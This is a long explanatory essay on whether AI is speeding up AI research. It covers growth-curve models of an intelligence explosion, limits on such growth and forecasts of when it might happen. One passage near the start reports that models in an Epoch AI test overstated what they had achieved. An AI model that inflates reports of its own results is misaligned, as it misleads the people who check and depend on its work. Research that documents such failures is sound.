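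The failures in the other two tests also involved judgement about the results. The models in Epoch AI's test overstated what they had achieved, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave answers that the people who knew the questions best would not accept. A laboratory running thousands of such agents would need people or a better AI to separate the good results from the bad. Two research questions and one training method are a very small sample, so it is too early to say how often such failures occur.

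The tests suggest that AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions and check the answers. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has accelerated even though AI makes few important contributions on its own. Anthropic draws a more ambitious conclusion. According to The Decoder, the company says it is unclear whether today's training methods can give models good research taste, but points out that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental work, which Claude now does well. By this reasoning, the acceleration could compound even if Claude never had a great idea. The acceleration would still slow if researchers used up the improvements that the last great idea had made possible.

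### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

Nearly all the evidence for acceleration concerns narrow capabilities. METR limits its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader ability in the real world is uncertain. Gains on narrow tasks might not extend to broader ability because of how models are trained. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a computer can do the scoring, as in programming and mathematics. Nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction, because its value may take years to appear.

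Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements of public models, adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

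The failure at designing tests matters more than the one in philosophy, because designing tests is part of AI research. But it shows only the level models have reached. To know whether broad capabilities are accelerating, we would need to compare how several generations of models do on the same open-ended tasks.

Even on checkable tasks, the scale used to measure AI progress can create or hide an acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability rose at a constant rate, progress measured by task length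 would seem to speed up between two and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards.

One early sign suggests that gains on some tasks do not automatically carry over to others. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress there stayed steady because developers had not trained models for such conditions. If that is right, the acceleration in the other measures partly reflects what developers chose to train models for.

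Revenue may be a better guide to broad usefulness, since customers pay for work they need. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth could accelerate like this even if no company sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if two companies start with equal revenue and one grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second. Anthropic growing more than tenfold a year once it made up most of the total would be stronger evidence of acceleration.

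The most direct evidence that benchmark gains carry over to research would come from research itself. Every few months, experts could judge AI and human answers to new, unpublished questions without knowing which were which. If models began passing these tests soon after each jump on the benchmarks, training on checkable tasks would probably be improving their judgement too. Companies could also publish the length of the tasks that AI completes in their ordinary work. Naam found that at OpenAI and Google these tasks were more than 30 times shorter than expected from benchmark trends. A shrinking gap would show that practical ability was catching up.

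A software explosion would not need all of these signs. AI could remain poor at philosophy and video editing and still do everything required to improve AI. To do this without any human involvement, it would need to be able to choose good research questions and recognise wrong answers, which are among the hardest skills to train with an automatic score.

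## How steep the growth could be, and where it would stop

If AI learned to choose good research questions and recognise wrong answers, a company could automate its research completely. How capability grew after that would depend on how much each improvement added and how long it took to feed into the next. The table gives an example of each of the main possibilities. In all of them, the first doubling takes a year.

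| Curve | Time each doubling takes | Years to 5 doublings (32-fold) | Years to 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | Years to 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 20 per cent longer than the one before | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |
| Steady exponential | 12 months | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Temporary spurt | 12 months, then three of 3 months each, then 12 months again | 2.8 | 7.8 | 18 |
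| Faster exponential | 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5, then 1 month each | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Faster than exponential, no singularity | 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Finite-time singularity | 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last three curves are hard to tell apart at first, since all reach a thousandfold improvement in two to three years. The faster exponential stays ahead of the curve listed below it until the 30th doubling, a billionfold improvement.

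Any of these curves would eventually flatten out. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that friction usually slows such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches a singularity, but that nobody knows where this would happen for automated AI research. One meaning of "singularity" listed in *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) is the middle of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.

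### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In the toy model that Ord takes from Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. The model becomes absurd towards the end. The tenth doubling ends about a day and a half before the four-year mark, and the twentieth would require designing, building and switching on a faster computer in two minutes.

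Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more careful. It assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every four years, and that this rate rose in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. The date of the singularity then depended on how much people spent on artificial ones. If they spent enough in the first year to match the whole human profession, the equations reached infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Spending a hundred times less therefore made the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computers made up for much of the difference.

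Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He thought the weak point of his equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past progress had needed completely new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for several more tenfold improvements, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought the artificial research community would very probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

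The roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much this result depended on optimistic assumptions. His first model, in Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, which then produce knowledge faster. He considered this too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. When he weakened the assumption, the singularity proved surprisingly robust. It disappeared if total computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, but remained if computing power grew with the square of knowledge.

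Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined the boundary between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that doesn't. If x is computing power and grows at a rate of x², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. At a rate of x^1.01, it takes 100 units. If x grows at a rate of x × (1 + log x), it rises faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Squaring the term in brackets makes x reach infinity in finite time again.

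Whether a growth equation has a singularity may have little practical importance. The equation dx/dt = x × (1 + log x) has none and dx/dt = x^1.01 has one, but the first gives faster growth for any x between 1 and about 10²⁸¹, which covers any range that could matter.

### Ord's conditions for a singularity

Ord gives a general test, which he calls the blow-up condition. Let f(A) be the speed at which capability grows when it has reached the level A. The next small gain, dA, then takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

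time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the doubling times add up to a finite total, there is a singularity. When f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, successive doublings take ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a unit of time, and so on, for a total of 1. When f(A) = A log A, the doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly like the series in the table (12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months). That series has no finite total, so there is no singularity, although the thousandth doubling comes after about seven and a half years and the millionth after about 14.

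Growth like this is conceivable. If each AI researcher benefited slightly from the work of all the others, so that individual output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, total progress would be proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily cancel this small benefit, so Ord considers this a narrow possibility as long as the equation is continuous.

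Most economic models of AI research use the basic growth law, which leaves out this possibility, so modellers who choose that law have partly assumed the most dramatic outcome.

The larger problem with continuous equations is that they let every improvement speed up the next one instantly. In reality, an AI system has to find an improvement, and the company has to test it and build it into the next system, before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of one such round the *generation time*. He shows that capability has a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

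- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

Suppose each round takes a month and squares the AI's capability, which starts at 2. Capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes 4 billion in the fifth month. There is still no singularity, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any date. Now suppose the rounds take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, and each adds only 1 to capability. Capability then reaches infinity after 24 months, even though the gains per round are much smaller. If the rounds shorten in the same way but the gains also halve each time (½, ¼, ⅛), infinitely many rounds happen in 24 months, but capability, which again starts at 2, never reaches 3.

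The squaring example also shows why generation time differs from doubling time. Capability doubles once in the first month, twice in the second and 16 times in the fifth, so the doubling time quickly shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. Someone who looked only at the doubling times might wrongly predict a singularity.

Measuring growth over a limited period can't settle the matter either, because the conditions apply to the whole future of the process. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, growth is faster than exponential but never leads to a singularity. A doubling in the pace of progress, such as METR found at Anthropic, is compatible with every accelerating curve in the table. Ord suggests requiring the leading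 companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

### What happens when the loop can't get any shorter

A true singularity looks very unlikely, because generation times probably can't approach zero. Replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and improving the initial training of models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that directs it in seconds, but Ord expects these quick improvements to run out soon if the model itself doesn't change.

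Suppose each round of improvement doubles capability, and the rounds shorten from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5 but can never take less than one month. After four rounds and 22.5 months, capability is 16 times its starting level. If the rounds could keep halving in length, capability would reach infinity at the end of month 24. Because of the one-month minimum, it is only 32 times the starting level at that point and keeps doubling every month. By the end of the third year, it has grown about 130,000-fold.

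Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow a path like this, and divides it into phases:

0. People do the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

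Phase 2 depends on each round multiplying capability by a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount instead, capability would rise in a straight line once the generation time stopped falling.

This argument is convincing against infinite growth but much weaker against an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. In the example, the third year brings more than a thousand times as much progress as the first two combined. The speed of phase 2 would depend on the minimum generation time and the gain per round, and nobody has good estimates of either for fully automated research.

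Faster progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same. If AI made progress ten times as fast, companies would complete a decade of research at the human pace every year. In a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, but that he found one credible and thought even a temporary acceleration could make AI substantially riskier.

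### Ceilings and how much warning they would give

Ord describes several ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems very far ahead. A lower ceiling is the most intelligence the available resources could support. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and spreading to others would be slow. Silicon chips and neural networks have limits of their own, and the best possible versions of either might be far worse than what physics allows.

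Progress could also stop because the AI lacked training data in some fields, or because of a flaw in the system that started the process. So two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels. People who expect any explosion to produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine are assuming that only the highest of these limits would stop it.

Missing data could leave an AI brilliant but inexperienced. Ord told Wiblin that a superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble an extraordinarily bright new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run a large company. He guessed that such an AI might need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. Many copies could pool their experience, but they couldn't learn from events that hadn't happened yet.

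The simplest equation with a ceiling is the logistic curve,

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. When A is 1 per cent of K, it still grows at 99 per cent of its original rate. At half of K the rate has halved, and at 90 per cent of K it is a tenth of the original. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, capability could double 13 times, or about two thirds of the way on a logarithmic scale, before its growth rate fell by even 1 per cent. In this model, a smooth trend gives almost no warning of where it will end. A process with several smaller obstacles might slow down earlier and more gradually.

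AI would continue to affect the world even if the best systems stopped becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Companies could keep finding uses for AI as it got cheaper, long after it stopped getting more intelligent.

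### When infinity only means perfection

Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Suppose an AI completes 90 per cent of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point each month. It makes an average of one mistake every 10 tasks at the start, one every 20 after five months and one every 100 after nine. After ten months it stops making mistakes, so the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite. That average reaches a finite-time singularity even though the success rate rises in a straight line.

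Ord compares this with the early mathematics of black holes, in which a singularity at the edge turned out to be a product of the coordinates physicists used. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete behaves rather like the average time between failures. If it went to infinity, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Perfect reliability also wouldn't necessarily make the next generation of AI arrive sooner.

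The choice of measure can also make growth look steeper or gentler without removing a singularity. If capability is growing faster than exponentially, its logarithm may be growing only exponentially, or more slowly. But if capability reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Reliability behaves differently because it can't go above 100 per cent.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

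Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden avoided infinite growth by building a limit into their model of a software explosion, which they describe in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The simulation runs many times, drawing each of four inputs at random from a range:

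| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limit | 10⁶ times | 10¹¹ times | 10¹⁶ times |
| Effect of doubling the number of researchers on the speed of progress | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

The returns to research, r, fall steadily as software improves and reach zero at its limit. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and then slows down. With the middle values, r would fall to 1 when software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit on a logarithmic scale, a gain of roughly 70-fold out of a possible hundred-billionfold.

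Forethought measures the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, counting improvements in both chips and software. Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years. In 57 per cent of the simulation's runs, at least three years of progress happen within one year, and in 18 per cent, at least ten years do. Thirty years of progress in one year would need either a far higher limit on software or a radically new approach to AI.

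These figures depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. The model assumes that software has provided half of recent progress, so with a fixed number of chips, software must improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one year, and 20 times as fast to fit in ten. The range for the initial speed-up already gives a 60 per cent chance of at least six times and a 17 per cent chance of at least 20 times. So the results are almost the same as if progress had jumped to a new speed and stayed there, with no further feedback.

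The feedback matters much more over shorter periods. Fitting three years of progress into four months requires an 18-fold speed-up. The initial jump alone is that large in only about 21 per cent of cases, but the simulation reaches this pace in 41 per cent. It fits ten years into four months in 12 per cent of runs, although no initial speed-up in the range is nearly large enough to do so alone. In this model, self-sustaining acceleration mostly produces short, very fast bursts that soon use up the easy improvements.

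The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Five AI researchers gave answers that implied software progress would be 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how the question was worded. Other methods gave figures from 5 to more than 400 times, partly because they were based on AIs of different ability. Forethought chose a lower middle value of 8 to be cautious. For r, it started with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and made five adjustments, which raised the estimate to about 4 and then lowered it to its middle value of 1.2.

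How far training efficiency could improve before reaching a limit is even more speculative. Forethought uses the same estimate for the human brain as Eth and Davidson. It assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ operations, so training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain.

It then lists ways to do better than the brain. People don't live long enough to learn everything their brains could hold, and they spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. Brain cells can't share information as freely as the parts of a neural network can, and people communicate through slow and imperfect language. Multiplying generous estimates for all of these gives a further gain of 10¹⁴, which Forethought cut to 10¹⁰ because some of these advantages probably overlap. The largest measured gain in training efficiency that it could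 find was about a hundredfold over three years, far below even the low end of its range.

Forethought's conclusions changed little when it assumed companies would use some of their software gains to shorten training. But this version of the model sets no minimum training time, so it doesn't test Ord's objection. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually before it can fully automate it. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one was 59 per cent, and the chance of fitting in ten rose to 32 per cent, mainly because that version started with higher returns and more room for improvement.

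Assuming that returns fall steadily makes a plateau certain and favours a short acceleration. Forethought accepts that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. The acceleration would last much longer if returns stayed high until software was close to its limit, but the explosion would fizzle out if returns fell sharply early on because researchers lacked computing power for large experiments.

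### Growth spurts

In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden treat software as a single quantity, which favours a smooth curve. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if AI can improve only some of the algorithms used to build a model. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process twice as efficient makes the whole system 1.33 times as efficient. Making it ten times as efficient raises the figure to 1.8, and no improvement to that process alone can take it above 2. An acceleration that looked self-sustaining would therefore stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

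A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already close to the best possible. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed of the calculations. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go.

The easier parts, where AI can cheaply check its work, might include making a finished model run faster or getting better answers out of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. If AI learned to improve the harder parts just as gains from the easier ones ran out, the spurts of progress could merge into one long acceleration. If each new skill took years to arrive, progress would look more like a series of spurts with slow periods between them.

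Computing power could produce a similar pattern. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. Suppose training compute is 100 and algorithm quality rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Further improvements to the algorithms then make no difference while training compute stays fixed. But if AI raised algorithm quality to 200 or more during this plateau, doubling training compute would make the next model four times as capable. A company that had seemed stuck could therefore make sudden progress when its next data centre opened.

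## When it might happen: forecasts and how they are made

A forecast of when AI will "take off" may give a date for any of three events: the full automation of AI research, the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, or the arrival of AI far beyond human experts. The acceleration could start before full automation, after it or never, and it would produce AI far beyond experts only if it lasted long enough. If AI could do all AI research by 2028 but the returns to research were poor, AI far beyond experts might still be decades away.

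Many forecasts instead give a date for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term that different people use for any of these events or for the automation of most jobs. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, defines more precise milestones. An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI so capable that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The company might still keep some people, because a mixed team could be better than either. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

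Few people directly forecast when a self-sustaining acceleration will start, because that depends on the strength of the feedback loop, not on what a particular AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was getting stronger but did not say when it would be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The simplest method extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete in METR's tests. Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 3.1 hours. Suppose AI could automate research once it handled tasks of a working month, or 167 hours. Task length would have to double 5.75 times, which would take about two years, until spring 2028, at the recent rate of one doubling every 4.3 months.

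The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. The table also uses METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling and the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark trends and ordinary work at OpenAI.

| What AI must be able to do | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks in tests | 2028 | 2029 |
| Year-long tasks in tests | 2029 | 2031 |
| Month-long tasks in ordinary work | 2030 | 2032 |
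| Year-long tasks in ordinary work | 2031 | 2034 |

The doublings could also speed up. If each took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 4.3 months, AI would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2027 and year-long tasks in mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) identifies two huge weaknesses of the method: people disagree strongly about whether to expect such a speed-up, and nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

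Ryan Greenblatt used task lengths more cautiously in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He thought AI had only about a 25 per cent chance of handling month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028, because task length would have to double every 96 days. Partly for this reason, he cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 per cent. Task length then grew faster than that, so a doubling every 110 days from the Mythos Preview result would be enough to reach month-long tasks by the start of 2028.

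### Milestones and multipliers

A staged model estimates how long people would take to get between milestones without AI, then divides by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up the research. Suppose people would need five years to get from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and another 15 years to reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If AI makes progress five times as fast in the first stage and 15 times as fast in the second, each stage takes a year, for a total of two years. If both multipliers are half as large, the total is four years. If people would also have needed twice as long as estimated, the total rises to eight years.

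The multipliers therefore depend on disputed assumptions about returns to research, experimental compute and training time. A staged model makes these assumptions explicit but can't show whether they are correct.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in a detailed scenario where AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s, and readers could treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

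The scenario contains many specific predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, checked in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Counting from publication in April 2025, the scenario's takeoff begins after 21 months and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With a later preliminary estimate of 75 per cent, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both calculations apply a single rate to everything, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

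The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Over 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI better than the best engineers moved later, to 2029, and Eli Lifland's to about 2032, according to FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the delay as confirmation that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

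### Why the group returned to 2027

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance of it before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

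Their main reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then tried several ways of getting from this figure, and from Anthropic's other data, to a date:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
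|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their staged model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each point on the capabilities index adds to research | July to December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
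| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Forecasters can extrapolate from staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity to a date for full automation. Suppose staff estimate that AI makes researchers four times as productive, which is a gain of 3 above the unaided level. If this gain doubles every six months, and full automation corresponds to 25 times the unaided level, or a gain of 24, then full automation is three doublings, or 18 months, away. If staff overestimated and are only twice as productive, the gain is 1 and the same calculation gives about 27 months.

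The automation data are even more sensitive to the choice of curve. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. A straight line through those figures reaches 100 per cent after another 15 months. An S-curve, the usual shape for the spread of a technology, reaches 99 per cent after eight. Neither projection accounts for how much harder the last tasks might be. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's data to get a date similar to that of Lifland and colleagues. Todd's forecast has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

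Most of these methods start from the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The earliest date is also the least reliable. Before METR's report, the most aggressive version of the staged model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues based their forecast on the runs that happened to match, but such a large miss could also mean that the model is wrong. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

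METR also said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale, AI would be speeding up progress about 1.2 times, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year. Most of the reason for the revision would then disappear, so the forecast for 2027 depends heavily on one alarming but uncertain measurement.

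Other forecasters have moved towards earlier dates. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). In May, Jack Clark gave at least a 60 per cent chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. In October he went further in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), writing that the world was in "the early stages of the singularity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark and Altman know things that outsiders don't, but their companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

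### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. In the largest published survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 50 per cent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. An older and smaller survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), produced a median date of 2040 to 2050.

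Analysts get a date like 2047 by combining many people's probabilities. Suppose three researchers put the chance of such AI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so 2047 becomes the group's date, even though two of the three strongly disagree about whether it will happen by then.

The wording of the question matters even more. The same survey asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Yet AI Impacts defined the two milestones in almost the same way, and a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A range shows the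 uncertainty better than a single year, but the answers to the two questions are still inconsistent.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it. But their answers to a more recent survey were too pessimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

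### Panels and markets

Researchers who run a forecasting panel question the same people repeatedly and can later check their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, economists, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and others. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

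The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Because these figures are conditional, they make AGI look closer than the experts thought. Multiplying them by 80 per cent gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, and the probability doesn't pass 50 per cent until the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave a conditional date of 2047.

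Prediction markets use bets instead of surveys. If a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date trades at 30 cents, people usually read the price as a 30 per cent chance. For distant dates, that estimate can be much too low. A trader who could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere would pay only 30 cents for a 44 per cent chance of receiving $1 in ten years. Traders may also doubt that money will be worth much to them after an intelligence explosion, which would lower the price further. Markets are better suited to questions that can be settled within a year or two.

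The main current forecasts are:

| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | At least 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
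| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 50 per cent by 2047 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50 per cent by 2116 |

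Some of these forecasts are compatible, because AI could take over AI research in 2028 and still need decades to learn every occupation. But the panel's 20 per cent chance by 2039 can't be reconciled with a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and some members may have doubted that a majority would agree or that the AI would be cheap enough, but these factors seem too small to explain the difference.

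Economists who study long-run growth tend to expect still later dates. Nordhaus concluded from his tests that any economic singularity was many decades away, and Hanson expected the next great change in growth within centuries. Both were forecasting effects on the whole economy, which could come long after a software explosion. The panel's experts also expected large but not unprecedented effects. They gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, a 24 per cent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture's, and an 11 per cent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans.

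### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early forecasters were mostly too optimistic. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, and Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Moravec was among the first to estimate the brain's computing power and predict when computers would match it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this method to him, Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Computers got faster about as he expected, but by 2010 nobody knew how to give them humanlike abilities.

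Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 looked far too early for most of that period, but four years of it remain. Kurzweil's predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 could also still come true. A few well-known successes wouldn't show that the methods behind them were good, because people have made many predictions about AI and some were bound to be close.

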